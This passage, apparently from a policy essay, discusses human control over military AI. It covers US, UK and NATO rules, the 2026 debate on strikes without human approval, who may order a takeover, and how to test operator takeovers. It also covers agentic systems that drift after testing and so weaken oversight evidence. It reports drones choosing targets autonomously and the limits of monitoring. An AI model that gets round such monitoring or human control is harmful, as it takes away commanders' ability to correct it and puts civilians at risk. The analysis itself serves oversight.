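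The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, dated 5 June 2026, gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to revise the directive and ordered a review every year after that. No revised text appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 version is the latest available. The memorandum calls for military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its results "and take corrective action as needed". It also directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval, so a manufacturer could not stop a faulty aircraft on its own initiative.

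Congress may go further. A Senate committee's draft defence bill would require ways to intervene in or shut down a system, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and adequate monitoring data for the people in charge, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would also create a central record of failures and near misses. The final bill was still pending in October, when the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* discussed a related provision.

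### Britain and NATO

Britain's equivalent is the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024), which covers military AI in general, not only weapons. *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, lists its five principles as human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. None of these is a trigger for human takeover. *Human in the loop*, from the British AI security laboratory LASR, cites JSP 936 as policy support for operators being able to supervise, intervene in or override what an AI does. JSP 936 mentions trust in its opening pages, but it means other people's trust that the ministry will use AI responsibly.

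NATO's members agreed six principles for military AI in 2021. Under one of them, governability, members should be able to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. The US directive has almost the same wording. None of the six principles refers to an operator's trust.

Leaving trust out is defensible because trust is so often misleading. The bigger weakness is that the operator must still decide whether a swing to the west counts as "unintended behaviour". The principles also don't specify how quickly she must be able to act, so a stop button that takes 20 seconds to work would comply with NATO's wording but be useless against a missile.

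### The 2026 debate over who chooses the target

Since 2022, the British government has promised "context-appropriate human involvement" in selecting and engaging targets. At the end of May 2026, the Financial Times reported in *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* that ministers were re-examining whether a human should always choose the target of a lethal weapon. Al Carns, then the armed forces minister, said a human must always be in the loop, but the forces need to be able to take the human out when required (also reported by To Vima).

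Supporters of a change point to the enemy's behaviour. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) quotes one official as saying that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop", and reports that other NATO countries are debating similar changes. It also reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts them off from their operators.

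Jamming is a better argument against requiring human control than the enemy's indifference to it. If every drone has to abandon its attack when it loses its link, the enemy can defeat the drones with a jammer. The enemy's indifference does not show that human control slows British forces down.

Jessica Dorsey, an international lawyer, warns in Gadget Review's *UK Military Looks At Allowing Lethal Strikes With Zero Human Intervention* that allowing such strikes could strain the law on responsibility, foreseeability and the protection of civilians. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026), written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, nobody could tell whether machines that choose their own targets kill more civilians than people do.

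Ramos, the former Ranger platoon leader, thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean or in orderly airspace, where little can confuse a sensor. In close combat on the ground, he thinks only a person can judge whether a child crouching by a road is playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. The distinction is useful, but an airspace can stop being orderly within minutes, as the Patriot crews found.

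People and machines can share the choice of a target, as they did when a Russian drone killed three civilians at a Ukrainian petrol station in July. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), citing a New York Times investigation, reports that operators directed the drone to the station and its AI then picked the specific target, probably the propane tanks. A rule that a human must choose the target would have made little difference if choosing the station counted as choosing the target.

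Britain's stated policy had not changed by December. Luke Pollard, a defence minister, told parliament that people must be involved when forces use weapons that detect, select and engage targets, according to UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*. Britain also joined a United Nations consensus to prepare a new document on how the laws of war apply to such weapons, although it used to say that existing law was enough. The talks may lead to a binding agreement.

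"Context-appropriate" involvement could mean approving each shot, or setting an area and a time limit hours earlier. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, argue that Britain needs firmer safeguards as its new government pushes ahead with military AI. Drone Wars UK reports in *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* that a ministry taskforce has exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls and £100 million to speed up adoption.

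### Who may order a takeover

Directive 3000.09 requires care from everyone who authorises, directs or operates a weapon, but it does not specify how to resolve disagreements between them. That depends on the chain of command and the rules of engagement. A superior can normally order an operator to take over or to leave the AI in control, and the operator must obey unless the order is unlawful.

Suppose the F-22 pilot wants to call off an attack by the YFQ-44A because she doubts it has identified the target correctly, but her mission commander tells her to let it continue. She must refuse if she can see that the target is an ambulance, but her duty is less clear if she only has a bad feeling, which she has just a few seconds to explain over the radio.

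One sensible rule lets anyone stop an action but only the commander restart it. US Army firing ranges work this way, since anyone who sees a danger can call a ceasefire. The rule suits a strike that can wait, but not a ship under missile attack. The ship's captain should decide before the battle who may abort an interception and on what grounds.

Conversely, a general may order a takeover that the operator knows she can't carry out, perhaps because the link is too slow. He would do better to order the result he wants, such as "stop the attack", and let her choose between taking control and sending the aircraft home.

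Orders of that kind are the basis of mission command, a philosophy that NATO has adopted. Leaders state their intent, the risk they will accept and the outcome they want, and trust subordinates to decide how to achieve it. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose extending this to machines. They think "meaningful human control", the usual phrase in debates on autonomous weapons, assumes machines with little autonomy and a person who micromanages them. Under "meaningful human command", the person would direct the machine more as an officer directs a subordinate unit.

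Hepworth and colleagues assess which principles of mission command a machine could satisfy. They answer "Yes and No" for several of them, depending on the context. They illustrate the concept with a fictional military scenario rather than a trial. Their proposal describes well what the F-22 pilot does when she gives a directive, but someone still has to turn a commander's intent into limits that software can check.

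Even when the rules allow an override, rank can discourage it. In an example from civil aviation, a KLM flight engineer at Tenerife in 1977 asked whether another jet was still on the runway. His captain, one of the airline's most senior pilots, assured him it was clear and continued the takeoff. The collision killed 583 people. Similarly, a junior officer who doubts an AI system that her general has praised would have to contradict the general as well as the system.

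Tempo adds to the pressure to approve targets. If an officer reviews 60 recommended targets an hour and challenging one takes ten minutes, each challenge puts her ten targets behind. Everyone in the headquarters can see the backlog, but not the mistake she may have prevented. If her superiors count only approvals, she will soon learn to stop challenging recommendations.

### Who takes the blame

In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named a related problem the "moral crumple zone". When an automated system fails, the nearest human takes the blame despite having had little control over the system, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The name comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

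One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, and they stalled the aircraft. They hadn't designed the sensors or the autopilot, or decided how much they would practice flying by hand, though it was natural to blame them for the stall.

A takeover trigger could create more cases like this. If software hands a pilot a failing aircraft five seconds before impact, the log will accurately show that she was in control when it crashed.

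The usual military reply is that command responsibility already covers delegation, because a commander can delegate authority but remains responsible for the result. Australian doctrine, which Hepworth and colleagues quote, attributes responsibility, authority and accountability to a commander. On this view, an officer who gives an AI system a job it can't do has failed in the same way as one who sends an untrained platoon. Ramos took this view after his platoon's mistaken shooting in 2009, when he immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own.

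This is a good reply for discipline and careers but a weaker one for criminal law. A commander can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes that her subordinates commit. Software can't commit a crime, so if nobody meant to hit civilians and nobody was reckless, there may be no crime for her to answer for.

The reply is also about who ought to be responsible, while Elish's argument is about who actually gets blamed. A fair inquiry would ask whether the operator had the information, time and authority to stop the system. If she lacked any of these, the inquiry should look at the people who put her in that position. The Senate draft would help because it requires systems to record the data and logic behind target selection. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) discusses oversight throughout a system's life, which could bring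 its designers and buyers into the inquiry too.

### Testing a takeover before deployment

Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests against an adaptive enemy. Before fielding a weapon that needs senior review, officials must also verify that its displays, training and doctrine let people exercise judgement over it. The directive sets no pass mark for takeovers. To set one, testers would have to put trained operators in a simulator or on a range with the real software, then stage events for which the testers already know the right response.

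| Planted event | Right response | What a wrong response would show |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft's position estimate drifts | Restrict it or take over | A missed or late takeover |
| The aircraft takes an odd route for a good reason | Leave it alone | A needless takeover |
| The AI confidently recommends the wrong target | Reject it | Overtrust |
| Testers cut the link | Rely on the fallback state | Confusion about who has control |
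| A superior plays down a real fault | Object, and stop the action if waiting is safe | Deference to rank |

Suppose testers run 400 segments and plant a fault in 40 of them. Operators take over in time in 30 of those cases, too late in four and not at all in six. They also take over in 18 of the 360 segments without a fault. They missed or were late for 25% of the necessary takeovers, and 18 of their 52 takeovers (35%) were unnecessary. Testers have to report both figures, because operators who take over constantly will never miss a fault.

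They should also record what happened after each takeover. If operators corrected the fault in only 20 of the 30 timely takeovers, half of all the faults still ended badly. These outcomes should be compared with what the AI or its fallback state would have done if nobody had intervened.

A fault in every tenth segment would make operators far more alert than they would be on a quiet night in service. Testers could instead plant one fault in each four-hour shift, but operators would then have to catch all 59 faults planted over 236 hours to show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 5%. The Pentagon office that would oversee such tests under the Senate draft faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

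Testers could measure trust without making its loss the trigger for takeover. If some crews rated their trust after each segment, testers could see whether it fell before real failures or mostly before sound decisions that looked odd. The other crews would give no ratings, in case being asked about trust made people suspicious.

Operators may do badly because they were poorly prepared. *Principles into Practice* summarises an argument by Roff and Danks that military acquisition and training do not give operators a deep enough understanding of autonomous weapons to trust them properly. Roff and Danks recommend better training, more transparent designs and continuing evaluation.

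### Systems that change after the test

A takeover test is good evidence only while the system stays the same. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which will use AI agents to continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined whether current methods could test such a system rigorously.

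A review of 240 documented testing practices found eight assumptions behind them, such as that a system behaves repeatably and that test evidence stays current. AI agents weaken all eight. An agent chooses its own sources and tools, and may remember what it did last week. After a month of use, it is no longer quite the system that testers examined, even if nobody has updated it, so accurate test results may still be a poor guide to how it behaves now.

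Richard and colleagues conclude that the documented methods cannot support a broad claim that such a system is safe. If the methods mature, they could support narrower claims, such as how an agent behaves within a tightly limited mission. Where evidence is impossible to get, the researchers suggest attaching expiry conditions to approvals and making a named person responsible for the remaining risk.

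The review identifies human supervision as a fourth area of weakness, alongside specifying a system, keeping it stable and combining it with others. Agents can shorten the time a person has to intervene, and an operator's presence does not guarantee oversight. The review does not assess how to test supervision, which would take experiments with people. Operators can also calibrate their reliance only against a known level of performance. The review uses illustrative scenarios and presents no evidence that anyone has yet used its scheme to approve a fielded system.

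Takeover tests would benefit from expiry conditions. A unit might treat its result as out of date when the underlying model changes, an agent gains a new tool, or an agent has accumulated 30 days of memory. The unit could then repeat a shorter version of the test with its own operators.

### Readiness levels that include trust

Engineers often rate a technology's maturity from 1 to 9 on a scale that NASA devised. In *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022) propose a scale that rates autonomous space systems on both readiness and trust. They developed it through a partnership of the US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites.

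They added trust because autonomy transfers some authority from people to a machine, whereas older readiness scales assumed a human controller. Testing is also harder in space because engineers can't fully reproduce its conditions on Earth, and a collision in orbit could create debris that causes further collisions. The system isn't much use until several groups trust it, including the engineers who test it, the operators who decide when to rely on it, and the people who want its results.

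This is the only proposal here that makes trust a formal part of approval. Rating readiness and trust separately could reveal a mismatch that a single number would hide. High readiness with low trust would suggest undertrust, which training might correct. If operators highly trusted a system with low readiness, that would be a reason to keep it out of service.

Hobbs and colleagues mention a pilot who thought a single mistake would probably lead pilots to switch off an automated system. If one ordinary error can do that, a system could lose its trust rating without becoming less reliable, so the rating would need careful handling. Their paper applies the levels to a design reference mission, an imagined mission that engineers use for planning. A real trial would have to follow systems into service and check whether those with higher ratings needed fewer takeovers.
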